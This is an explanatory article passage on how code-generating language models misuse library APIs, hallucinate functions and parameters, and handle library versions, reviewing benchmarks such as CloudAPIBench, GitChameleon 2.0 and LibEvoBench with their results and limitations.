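re.sub("cat", "dog", "Cat cat", re.IGNORECASE)        # runs, returns "Cat dog"
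re.sub("cat", "dog", "Cat cat", flags=re.IGNORECASE)  # correct, returns "dog dog"
```

The third call passes the right value in the wrong position. Python treats `re.IGNORECASE` as the `count` argument, and because the constant equals 2, the call replaces at most two matches and remains case-sensitive. Since version 3.13, Python has issued a `DeprecationWarning` for this kind of call but still runs it.

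Swapped arguments also run if both have a suitable type. The function `precision_score` in scikit-learn expects the actual labels first and a model's predictions second:

```python
actual    = [1, 1, 1, 0]
predicted = [1, 0, 0, 0]
precision_score(actual, predicted)  # 1.0
precision_score(predicted, actual)  # 0.33
```

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. A precision call with the true and predicted labels swapped returns recall, the share of actual positives that were predicted correctly, which is a plausible number with a different meaning. Some swaps happen to raise an error. `date(2026, 25, 12)` raises a `ValueError` because there is no 25th month, but `date(2026, 5, 12)` returns 12 May without an error, even if the programmer meant 5 December.

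Library authors can prevent such swaps with a bare asterisk in the signature, as in `pandas.concat`. OpenMV's *Arguments* gives the example `crop(buffer, *, x, y, w, h)`, where calling `crop(buffer, 0, 0, 100, 100)` raises a `TypeError`.

A wrong type can also go unnoticed. `",".join(["abc"])` returns `abc`, but `",".join("abc")` returns `a,b,c`, because Python treats a string as a sequence of characters. Some functions have no single right type. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (2025) gives the example of Matplotlib's `plot`, which accepts several types for its x and y values.

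When a library changes a parameter's default value, the same call can return a different result. In pandas 1.5, `df["phone"].str.replace(r"\D", "")` removes everything except digits from a column of phone numbers, because the method by default treats `\D` as a search pattern for any non-digit. Pandas 2.0 changed the default of the `regex` parameter from `True` to `False`, so the same line looks for a backslash followed by a D, normally finds none and leaves the phone numbers unchanged.

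Functions with `**kwargs` can hide invented parameters:

```python
def fetch(address, timeout=10, **options):
    ...

fetch(address, time_out=60)
```

If `fetch` has a parameter `timeout=10` and collects other keywords in `**options`, Python puts a misspelt `time_out` into `options` and leaves `timeout` at 10. If `fetch` never reads `options`, the mistake raises no error. If it forwards them to another function, that function may raise a `TypeError`, and the traceback then ends inside the library instead of at the faulty line. Some libraries check the collected keywords themselves. For example, functions in boto3, the Python library for Amazon Web Services (AWS), accept any keyword and then raise a `ParamValidationError` for unknown ones, so a count of `TypeError`s misses these faults.

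### A taxonomy of misuse

Earlier taxonomies of the mistakes people make with libraries sort them by what is wrong (something is missing, redundant, replaced or outdated) and by where the mistake occurs, such as in a method or a parameter. Zhuo and colleagues built on these taxonomies, keeping "missing" and "redundant" and adding two categories for language models: "intent misuse" (a real function that doesn't suit the task) and "hallucination" (a function or parameter that does not exist). They dropped "replaced" and "outdated" because an isolated piece of code does not show which library version it was written for. Some of the functions they labelled as hallucinations may therefore have existed in an older version.

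The researchers sampled 3,000 distinct Python library calls and 3,000 Java ones from GitHub. In one task, the model filled in the function's name, given the code before it and the arguments after it. In the other, it wrote the arguments, given the code up to and including the function's name. The researchers tested GitHub Copilot and two open models with 7 billion parameters each, StarCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, and labelled the answers that differed from the original programmer's code. The table shows the results for Python.

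| Label | Functions: StarCoder | Functions: Copilot | Functions: Qwen | Arguments: StarCoder | Arguments: Copilot | Arguments: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent misuse | 30.4% | 25.0% | 23.6% | 7.4% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Hallucination | 40.9% | 33.0% | 29.4% | 31.3% | 25.0% | 23.0% |
| Missing item | 3.0% | 7.7% | 8.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 25.4% |
| Redundant item | 5.3% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 14.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
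| Acceptable | 20.4% | 27.3% | 32.5% | 20.0% | 28.0% | 34.4% |

Most errors in function names involved invented or unsuitable functions. Arguments were left out about as often as they were invented. Between a fifth and a third of the differing answers were not errors.

Multiplying these shares by how often each model failed to match the original gives a rough error rate. Qwen2.5-Coder reproduced 85.4% of the Python function names, and invented functions appeared in 29.4% of the remaining 14.6%, or about 4% of all its answers. The rate is about 10% for StarCoder and 12% for Copilot. The rates are probably higher for unfamiliar code, because the sample consists mostly of frequently used functions. Zhuo and colleagues excluded the files that StarCoder was trained on, but Qwen2.5-Coder and Copilot may have been trained on some of the others.

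The "hallucination" category also covers more kinds of argument errors than its name suggests. In one of the paper's Java examples, the model called a real function but passed the name of a menu list that did not exist in the project. In the sorting example's terms, this is a wrong value for a valid parameter.

Zhuo and colleagues then built Dr.Fix, a series of prompts that have a model detect, categorize, explain and correct a misuse. On a set with 103 wrong functions in Python, GPT-4o restored the original code 31 times with a simple repair prompt and 71 times with Dr.Fix. A version without the categories restored it 66 times, so they contributed little to this gain. The main benefit was that GPT-4o left more correct code alone. It accepted 3% of correct samples with the simple prompt and 84% with Dr.Fix, which still means a false alarm on about one in six.

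### Common and rare functions

How often a function appears in public code strongly affects whether models call it correctly. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured this with CloudAPIBench, a benchmark of 622 Python tasks that use AWS or Azure. Each task provides the imports, the necessary variables and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the function call.

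In one task, the comment describes getting the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment". The right function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, but Google's CodeGemma 7B wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which does not exist. The invented name follows the wording of the comment and the usual style of Azure's function names.

The researchers counted how often each function's name occurred in relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. They called functions with up to 10 occurrences low-frequency, those with 11 to 100 medium-frequency and the rest high-frequency. To score an answer, they built a stub (an empty function with the same signature as the correct function) and checked whether Python could bind the model's arguments to it. A call with swapped or unsuitable values can pass this check, so the scores are an upper limit on how many calls were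 correct.

| Model | HumanEval pass@1 | Valid calls, high frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 31.4% | 84.4% | 37.3% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 44.2% | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 52.5% | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and those of late 2026 are far stronger. The four models differed by less than 10 points on common functions. GPT-4o solved nine in ten HumanEval exercises but got fewer than four in ten calls to rare functions right.

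Jain and colleagues sorted the invalid calls to rare functions into three categories. For the largest model of each family, the shares were:

- **Non-existent function:** 53% to 59%.
- **Right function, invalid arguments:** 24% to 35%. In one example, CodeGemma passed `LifecycleHookToken` to an AWS function that has no such parameter.
- **Wrong existing function:** 11% to 17%. In one example, CodeGemma called `get_application_health` where the task required `get_deployed_application_health`.

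For GPT-4o, these shares mean that about a third of all its answers for rare functions named a function that does not exist.

*Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) gives a common explanation for the frequency effect. A few general-purpose functions account for much of library use, while many specialised functions appear in few projects. Training reduces a model's average error, so it favours the common functions. Newness may also play a part, since at least one of CloudAPIBench's rare functions was rare because AWS had only recently released it. The published scores do not separate new functions from old but obscure ones.

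Popularity was also linked to correct answers in Java. Wu, He and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT and two open models to list up to five useful methods for each of 2,397 classes in Java's standard library. They counted 58.1% to 84.1% of the suggested methods as nonexistent, but this includes real methods listed with a return type or parameters that didn't match the documentation. The prompt also excluded methods inherited from another class, which few programmers would do.

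### When documentation helps and when it harms

Jain and colleagues tested whether documentation could make up for missing knowledge. Their method, documentation augmented generation, has four steps:

1. The model writes a first version of the call.
2. A search tool uses that call to look for documentation of similar functions.
3. The tool adds what it finds to the start of the prompt.
4. The model writes the call again.

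The most useful parts of the documentation were the lists of required and optional arguments. In a test where the search always found the right function, the share of StarCoder2 3B's calls that were valid rose from 41.8% to 52.7% when the prompt added only the function's name, and to 86.8% when it added the name and these lists, which took about 53 tokens. The full documentation gave 88.7% but took 685 tokens.

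A real search tool sometimes returns the wrong page. The researchers simulated this by making the search find the right function only half of the time. The added documentation still improved calls to rare functions but worsened calls to common ones. GPT-4o's share of valid calls to common functions fell from 93.7% to 54.6%, because the added pages often described another function. GPT-4o may have lost more than the other models because it was trained to follow instructions, and the added text began with an instruction to use it as a reference. For StarCoder2 3B, documentation stopped harming calls to common functions only when the search was right more than 80% of the time.

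The solution was a selective version of the tool, which looks up and adds documentation only if the model's first call names a function that is not in an index of real ones, or if the model was unsure of the name. The model counts as unsure if it gave any token of the name a probability below 0.8.

| Model | Documentation | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
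| CodeGemma 7B | Never | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% | 46.9% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Always | 62.0% | 56.0% | 46.4% | 53.9% |
| CodeGemma 7B | Selective | 88.3% | 65.3% | 43.1% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | Never | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | Always | 69.3% | 64.0% | 51.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | Selective | 86.8% | 71.3% | 55.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4o | Never | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
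| GPT-4o | Always | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | Selective | 94.1% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

With the selective method, GPT-4o received documentation for only 3% of the tasks with common functions and 51% of those with rare ones. More than 40% of its calls to rare functions were still invalid. Both triggers check only the function's name, so they can miss cases where the model confidently names the right function but passes invalid arguments. The researchers chose the threshold using StarCoder2 3B on the same benchmark, so the gains may be somewhat smaller on other tasks.

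### A project's own functions

Programs also call functions that their own developers wrote, which a model may never have seen. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 200 pieces of code from an internal Huawei project, half of which called public libraries and half the project's own functions. Four open models wrote the calls: CodeLlama with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 and 6.7 billion. On average, 12.75% of the calls to public libraries contained a hallucination, compared with 85.25% of the calls to the project's own functions.

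These figures include calls with the wrong parameter pattern, such as arguments for a function that takes none, as well as invented functions. They seem to include real but wrong functions too. On the Java benchmark that the researchers built later, the share of calls with a hallucination and the share with the correct function name add up to between 100% and 104% for every model and method, which suggests that nearly all calls with a wrong name counted as hallucinations. The 85.25% is better read as the share of calls that were wrong in some way.

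The gap has two possible causes. The project's functions were absent from the models' training data and mostly absent from the prompt. When the researchers added a list of valid functions to the prompt, the error rate fell from 85% to 44%. Missing context therefore explains about half of the errors, but the models still made many mistakes when they could have copied the right name from the list. CloudAPIBench suggests that unfamiliarity is a separate cause, because its prompts had the same form for common and rare functions, and the models had serious trouble only with the rare ones.

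Later research also found that models make mistakes with unfamiliar functions even when the documentation is in the prompt. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested models on libraries they had probably not seen in training and gave them the exact specifications of the functions they needed. In one example, a model called `ndonnx.multiply` without first converting its input, although the prompt described both `ndonnx.multiply` and the conversion function, and the program stopped with a type error. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) found that when a model failed to use a newly added function described in the prompt, it invented another function 63% of the time.

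Chen, Jiang and colleagues built MARIN, a tool to address both problems. It analyses the project's code without running it, finds the functions available where the call occurs, and adds them to the prompt with an outline of related files. While the model writes the call, MARIN also blocks any token that could not lead to one of those functions, much as PackMonitor does for package names. It then checks whether the chosen function takes arguments and blocks the wrong kind of bracket.

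Huawei's PanguCoder 11B had a hallucination rate of 85.5% on 109 samples from the company's Java projects when the prompt contained only the unfinished function. The rate was 60.9% when the prompt also included similar code from the project, and 25.5% with MARIN. Each call took 0.235 seconds with MARIN instead of 0.205. On a public Java benchmark, most of the improvement came from the added context. When the prompt already contained that context, blocking invalid tokens lowered the rate by about 12 more percentage points.

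MARIN has the same limits as PackMonitor, and many of the remaining errors probably come from choosing a function that exists but is wrong for the task. MARIN is also harder to apply in Python than in Java, because Java code declares each object's type, while in Python a tool often has to guess which functions an object offers.

### Model size

The larger models in the Huawei study did only slightly better than the smaller ones. But the comparison covered only 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about today's largest models. In 2026, Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models of up to 671 billion parameters. They asked the models for code that could not exist, either because the request was impossible in theory or because it named a package, function or feature that nobody had made.

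| Type of request | Models up to 7 billion parameters | Models from 80 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible in theory | 84% | 32% |
| Non-existent package, function or feature | 88% | 61% |

The percentages show how often the models made something up instead of refusing or correcting the request. Larger models were much better at recognising impossible tasks than at recognising names that do not exist. A model can work out that two requirements contradict each other, but it has to know or look up whether a library contains a certain function. Because these prompts supplied the false name, they measure how readily a model goes along with a user's mistake, not how often it invents a function unprompted.

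Stronger models still struggle with unfamiliar functions, even when they can try them out. In *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026), models had to work out what functions do by calling them. Gemini 3 Flash and two Claude 4 models, Sonnet and Opus, did best, and hallucinations caused only 0.7% of their failures. Other causes included faulty reasoning and stopping before trying enough calls.

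## Writing code for a stated library version

Many projects use older releases of a library, so the newest release is often the wrong one to write code for. For example, to set the line endings in `to_csv`, a model has to write `line_terminator` for pandas 1.4 and `lineterminator` for pandas 2.0, so it needs the project's pandas version to choose the right argument.

Python projects usually list their packages in a file called `requirements.txt`. A line such as `pandas==1.4.4` pins the package, so pip installs exactly that version. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 of these files from public GitHub repositories for *LibEvoBench*. The pinned versions covered almost the whole release history of the libraries, and many were several years old. Some of these old pins probably come from abandoned projects whose files are no longer updated, but anyone who wants to run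 or repair such a project still needs code for its pinned version.

Active projects also stay on old versions because upgrading a library can force changes in all the code that uses it. Islah, Gehring and colleagues (2024) note in *GitChameleon* that some hardware works only with certain versions of common packages. Some calls counted in the deprecated usage rates reported earlier are correct in such projects.

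*Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) distinguishes choosing a suitable version of a library from writing code that works with a version someone else has chosen. The benchmarks below test only the ability to write code for a given version.

### VersiCode and LibEvolutionEval

For *VersiCode*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gathered code for more than 300 Python libraries and 2,000 versions from the libraries' own examples, research software and Stack Overflow. They hid a name, a line or a block of code and asked models to fill the gap. For most of the data, a script only compared the answer with the original text. For a smaller set, they installed the right library version and ran tests drafted by GPT-4 and checked by people. The table shows GPT-4o's pass@1 on that smaller set.

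| Part to fill in | Imports shown, version given | Imports shown, no version | No imports, version given | No imports, no version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 71.2% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 49.7% |
| One line | 51.8% | 51.1% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Several lines | 22.6% | 24.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% |

Stating the version number changed the score by about three points at most, and once lowered it. Including the import lines added 15 to 21 points. Accuracy on the larger set fell steadily from the 2015 releases to the 2023 ones. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of old code in the training data.

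*LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) covers eight libraries and takes the library version for each code sample from the project's `requirements.txt`. It scores from 0 to 100 how closely the library calls in a model's answer match those in the original code.

| Model | Library | Code only | With version | With version and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | PyTorch | 68.8 | 69.3 | 73.3 |
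| StarCoder2 7B | Matplotlib | 69.7 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | PyTorch | 64.3 | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Matplotlib | 52.5 | 53.1 | 66.7 |

The version number improved no model's score by more than one point, though Kuhar and colleagues call the benefit significant. Documentation helped more, but the researchers had Claude write the search queries from the correct answer, with the function's name and arguments removed, so a real search would probably find the right page less often.

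### GitChameleon 2.0

Both of these benchmarks use code that happened to be written for some version, and much of it would run on many others. Islah and colleagues instead used the libraries' changelogs to write 116 problems about specific changes, each with a test. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them, given ten attempts at each.

Not all of these problems depended on the version. One was to write a function, using NumPy 1.25, that checks whether all elements of an array are true. That release deprecated `np.alltrue` in favour of `np.all`, but `np.alltrue` still worked and the test checks only the result, so either function passes.

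*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) expanded the benchmark to 328 problems about 26 libraries. Each problem gives the model a task, some starting code and a library version, such as seaborn 0.13.0. The researchers run the model's answer in an environment with that exact version. Hidden tests determine the score, and a separate visible test lets a model correct its answer. Most of the versions date from 2021 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen code for them in training.

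The hidden tests are stricter than the earlier ones. One problem requires a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are distributed. GPT-4o-mini set the smoothing with `bw`, a parameter that seaborn deprecated in version 0.13.0 in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, and the answer failed the test for that reason. A failure in this benchmark therefore doesn't always mean the program crashed.

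The strongest models mostly solved about half of the problems when they answered once without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o1 scored between 48.5% and 51.2%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 55.2%, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 43.6%. Asking models to reason step by step before answering had mixed effects, and lowered o1's score from 51.2% to 41.2%.

The table compares three set-ups. In the second, a search tool adds three pages of documentation to the prompt. In the third, a model that fails gets the error from the visible test and tries again.

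| Model | Alone | With documentation | With the visible test's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 48.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 37.8% | 67.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with documentation, at 59.4%. The search tool found only about half of the relevant pages, even though it searched just 536 documents, each chosen for its relevance to some problem in the benchmark. Some of the remaining failures are therefore due to the search rather than the models' use of the pages.

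The error message helped more than documentation, and it helped the smallest models most. But it also revealed part of the answer, because the visible test checks the behaviour the problem is about. Scores rose more on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, so some corrections fixed only the case the model had seen.

Agents did not clearly outperform models without tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40% to 44% of the problems when it could only search the web and 51% to 55% when it could also run code. GPT-4o solved 24% to 34% with web search alone, compared with 49.1% without tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, scored 48.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same as the model alone, despite having internet and terminal access. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.0% with an open-source agent, four points higher than without one.

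An assistant can search the web and still misjudge what a library version includes. In one case, the task was to compute a Bessel function, a standard function in physics, with PyTorch 1.10. That release includes `torch.special.i0`, which computes it. The assistant searched the web several times without confirming this, then wrote its own formula, which was too inaccurate for large inputs. Looking up the name in the installed library would have shown that the function was available.

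Problems like this one, about features that a library added in a particular version, were the hardest. Plain models solved 25% to 50% of them, compared with 55% to 65% of problems about functions whose behaviour had changed. General coding ability only partly predicted performance. Across twelve models, scores correlated moderately with scores on SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from GitHub (r = 0.68), and hardly at all with scores on LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contests (r = 0.13).

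The benchmark has two important limits. Misra and colleagues did not measure how well people do on these problems. They also gave the version in every prompt and did not separate version errors from other errors. In one example, an agent called `lightgbm.compat.decode()` where LightGBM 3.0.0 has `decode_string()`. They attribute the error to the agent not following the stated version, but they don't show that `decode()` existed in any other version. The agent may have invented it.

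### The three tasks of LibEvoBench

Cipollone and colleagues built their benchmark to make this distinction. Its 124,426 items cover ten versions of PyTorch, ten of NumPy and nine of SciPy, a library for scientific computing. For each version, the researchers recorded which functions, methods and classes existed and what parameters they had. They counted an API as present only if they found it in both the official documentation and the installed library.

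Stable APIs have the same signature in all the versions studied. Evolving APIs are those that the maintainers added, removed or changed. Depending on the library, 33% to 71% of the APIs were evolving.

The benchmark has three tasks:

- **API calling.** The model fills in a missing call in code from a GitHub project that pins the library version.
- **API identification.** The model receives a module path, a version and a description without the name. For `scipy.fft.___` in SciPy 1.7 and "Compute the inverse fast Hankel transform", the answer is `ifht`.
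- **Signature recall.** The model receives a full name and a version and writes the signature from memory.

For API calling, the researchers varied the information in the prompt. In one item, a developer using PyTorch 2.2 wrote `torch.compile` to speed up a model, and the benchmark hides everything after `torch.`.

| Level | Information in addition to the surrounding code | Scored on |
|---|---|---|
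| L0 | None | Function name |
| L1 | Description of the function, with its name removed | Function name |
| L2 | The description and the version, as in `# requires: torch==2.2` | Function name |
| L3 | The function's name and the version, but no description | Parameters |

In signature recall, the score combines the share of the listed parameters that are right with the share of the right parameters that the model listed. If the signature has four parameters and a model lists three of them plus one that doesn't belong, both shares are 75%, and so is the score. The scoring script extracts only parameter names, so a wrong default value doesn't lower the score. The score therefore misses some of the changes that cause silent errors, such as the new default of `regex` in pandas 2.0.

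### Sorting errors with a lookup table

A script classifies each answer by looking it up in the record of all versions. The examples below use the same classes for pandas 2.0, where the correct answer is `pd.concat`.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The expected API | `pd.concat` |
| Invalid | Exists in this version, but is not the expected API | `pd.merge` |
| Anachronistic | Exists only in other versions | `df.append` |
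| Unknown | Exists in none of the recorded versions | `pd.stack_rows` |

For parameters, there is no invalid class. In pandas 2.0, `line_terminator` would be anachronistic for `to_csv`, and `newline_char` would be unknown.

A lookup gives the same result every time, unlike labelling by hand, but the class names don't exactly match their everyday meanings. An "invalid" answer may be a sensible alternative to the original programmer's call. An "unknown" parameter may work if the function accepts any keyword. An "anachronistic" function may still run, because the researchers treat a function as removed once it disappears from the documentation, even if its code remains in the library.

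### Scores on stable and evolving APIs

The researchers tested 13 models, without tools and with reasoning switched off. The table shows each model's average score over API identification, signature recall and API calling at L2 and L3. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is the number of points a model lost on evolving APIs divided by the number it lost on stable ones.

| Model | Stable | Evolving | Gap | Ratio of points lost |
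|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 83.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6 | 69.8 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
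| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 67.5 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 70.5 | 62.3 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 1.2 |

Every model scored lower on evolving APIs than on stable ones. The gap was small for the oldest releases and grew with newer ones, as scores on evolving APIs fell and scores on stable APIs hardly changed. Larger Qwen models scored higher than smaller ones, but their scores on evolving APIs fell at about the same rate.

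Cipollone and colleagues describe the gap between scores on stable and evolving functions as consistent across all libraries and tasks, but their detailed results contain exceptions. At least five models, including GPT-4.1, scored slightly higher on evolving functions when filling in NumPy calls from a description. The gap was widest in recalling signatures and in identifying PyTorch functions. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 99.0 on stable SciPy signatures and 80.1 on evolving ones.

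Very few wrong function names came from another version of the library. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, such names made up at most 1.1% of answers for any library. The other wrong names were either real functions that didn't match or names that no version contained. When identifying PyTorch functions that change across versions, GPT-5.1 gave a name that no version contained in 34.2% of answers and a real function that didn't match in 10.0%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.0% and 8.5%. The researchers conclude that models mostly confuse real functions rather than invent them, which holds for the newest models but not for GPT-5.1 on this task.

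When models recalled the signatures of evolving APIs, typically 6% to 14% of the parameters they listed came from other versions of the library, and 7% to 42% were unknown. The strongest models sometimes did better. For example, 3.7% of the parameters GPT-5.4 listed for SciPy came from other versions.

Errors of this kind are much rarer in actual calls. When GPT-5.5 filled in PyTorch calls at L3, 1.5% of its parameters were anachronistic, compared with 6.3% in signature recall. A call usually needs only a few parameters, and a model can leave out those it is unsure of. Signature recall is therefore a good measure of a model's knowledge, but it overstates how often generated code would fail.

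### Description, version number and reasoning

Adding a description of the function (L0 to L1) raised the share of correct names by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several functions often fit a gap in the code, so part of this gain comes from the description narrowing the choice rather than from knowledge of the library. Adding the library version as well (L1 to L2) brought no clear improvement.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that a version number prompts models to adjust their answers, but that the models lack the knowledge to adjust them correctly. The result may have a simpler explanation. A version number can help only if the right function name depends on the version, and a description taken from the documentation often fits only one function. Anachronistic names were also rare at L2. If they were about as rare at L1, for which there are no published figures, including a version number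 could have prevented only a few of them.

Signature recall would be a better test of whether version numbers help, because parameters change between versions. But the signature recall prompts always included the version, so there are no results from prompts without it for comparison.

The researchers also checked whether reasoning would close the gap. They repeated the PyTorch tests on three models that could reason before answering.

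| Model | Gap from oldest to newest release, no reasoning | With reasoning | Gain from version number, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.5 to 24.8 | 5.2 to 21.7 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5 to 20.2 | 5.5 to 17.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6 to 11.5 | 4.7 to 10.9 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Reasoning raised the scores and narrowed the gap by one to three points, but the gap still grew from the oldest release to the newest by about as much as it did without reasoning. Reasoning also made the version number slightly more useful.

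The newest releases came out near or after some models' knowledge cutoffs, which explains part of the growing gap but not all of it. The gap also grew for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are later than every release in the benchmark. For models with earlier cutoffs, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points across releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

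The researchers attribute the rest to how much code existed for each version when the models were trained. If so, much of the gap may be the same effect that Jain and colleagues found for rare cloud functions. A function that PyTorch added recently appears in little public code, and a model may not have learned its name even if it never confuses versions. Comparing the benchmark's stable and evolving functions can't separate the effect of rarity from that of version confusion, because new functions tend to be both rare and evolving.

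The gap also appeared in Django, Transformers and aiohttp, three libraries outside the main benchmark. Models may have seen some of the GitHub code in training, but the same pattern appeared in the two tasks that don't use that code.

### The Software Evolution Understanding Score

Cipollone and colleagues combine the results into one number, the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each version *v*, let *S* be the score on stable APIs and *E* the score on evolving ones. The balanced score *B* is their harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the lower of the two values:

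- *B* = 2*SE* / (*S* + *E*)
- SEUS = average of *B* over the versions − 0.5 × standard deviation of *E* − 0.5 × *A*

*A* is the rate of anachronistic errors on evolving APIs. The standard deviation measures how much *E* varies between versions, so a model with uneven knowledge gets a lower score. The final score is the average over all combinations of library and task.

The published table lists the two penalties after multiplication by 0.5. The calculation below starts from the published averages.

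| Step | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, *S* | 92.0 | 84.3 |
| Evolving, *E* | 86.4 | 71.7 |
| Harmonic mean of *S* and *E* | 89.1 | 77.5 |
| Stability penalty | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Anachronism penalty | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Result | 86.1 | 71.5 |
| Published SEUS | 86.0 | 70.6 |

For GPT-5.4, the harmonic mean is 2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / (92.0 + 86.4) = 89.1, and subtracting both penalties gives 86.1. The published score is 0.1 lower because the researchers take the harmonic mean for each version and then average the results, whereas this calculation uses scores already averaged across versions.

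When scores vary between versions, it matters whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging. Suppose a model scores 90 on stable APIs in two versions, and 90 and then 60 on evolving ones. The harmonic means are 90 and 72, which average 81. Averaging the evolving scores first gives 75, and the harmonic mean of 90 and 75 is 81.8. For GPT-5.4 the difference is so small that rounding could explain it. For GPT-4.1, whose scores varied much more between versions, it is 0.9. The reported average balanced score for GPT-4.1 is 76.6, and 76.6 − 4.5 − 1.5 gives the published 70.6.

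GPT-5.4 ranks above GPT-5.5 (85.1) because its scores were steadier across versions. But SEUS ranks the models almost exactly as their plain scores on evolving APIs do. Only GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which are 0.1 points apart on both measures, change places. Changing the penalty weights also barely changed the ranking.

### Are models "version-oblivious"?

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that current models are "version-oblivious" because of how they are trained, not because they lack capability. They base this on evidence that version numbers barely helped, that scores fell for newer releases, and that larger models and reasoning did not remove the gap. In 2024, Wu and colleagues and Kuhar and colleagues also found that version numbers helped little.

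The strongest evidence against the conclusion is that results have improved over time. The gap narrowed from 12.6 points for GPT-4.1 to 5.6 for GPT-5.4, and the share of anachronistic parameters in PyTorch signatures fell from 11.5% to 6.4%. A model with no version-specific knowledge could not score 86 on evolving APIs. The newest model in the test was GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, so the gap may have narrowed further since then.

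But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 both lost about 1.8 times as many points on evolving APIs as on stable ones. Newer models have a smaller gap because they make fewer errors of every kind. "Version-oblivious" is therefore too strong, but the evidence supports a lasting disadvantage on evolving APIs.

How much this disadvantage matters in practice depends on tools, which the main tests excluded. Cipollone and colleagues argue that a coding agent still writes most calls from memory and looks something up only if it recognises a gap in its knowledge. An old function that still runs does not reveal such a gap. When they offered Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch items, the model never used it. However, the prompt told the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged it from searching.

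When a call fails, an agent that runs its code sees the exception. In GitChameleon 2.0, a single error message raised GPT-4.1's score by 15 points. Error messages can't reveal an old function that still runs and gives the expected result, but that function is often an acceptable answer in a pinned project. Calls that run but return something different, like `value_counts` in pandas 2.0, are harder to deal with. LibEvoBench can't measure how often these occur because its script compares names and parameters without running the code.

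## Giving the model current documentation

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its prompt can include documentation written later. If the prompt includes the current documentation page for `pandas.concat`, the model is more likely to write that call instead of `df.append`, even if its training data mostly used the old method. The page doesn't change the weights, so it only affects responses to prompts that include it.

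Tools that add such pages automatically use retrieval-augmented generation. A typical tool works as follows:

1. It splits the documentation into passages and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
2. It converts the programming task into an embedding and selects the passages closest to it, often the top five.
3. It places these passages in the prompt before the task.
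4. The model writes the code, and both the passages and the weights affect the probability of each token.

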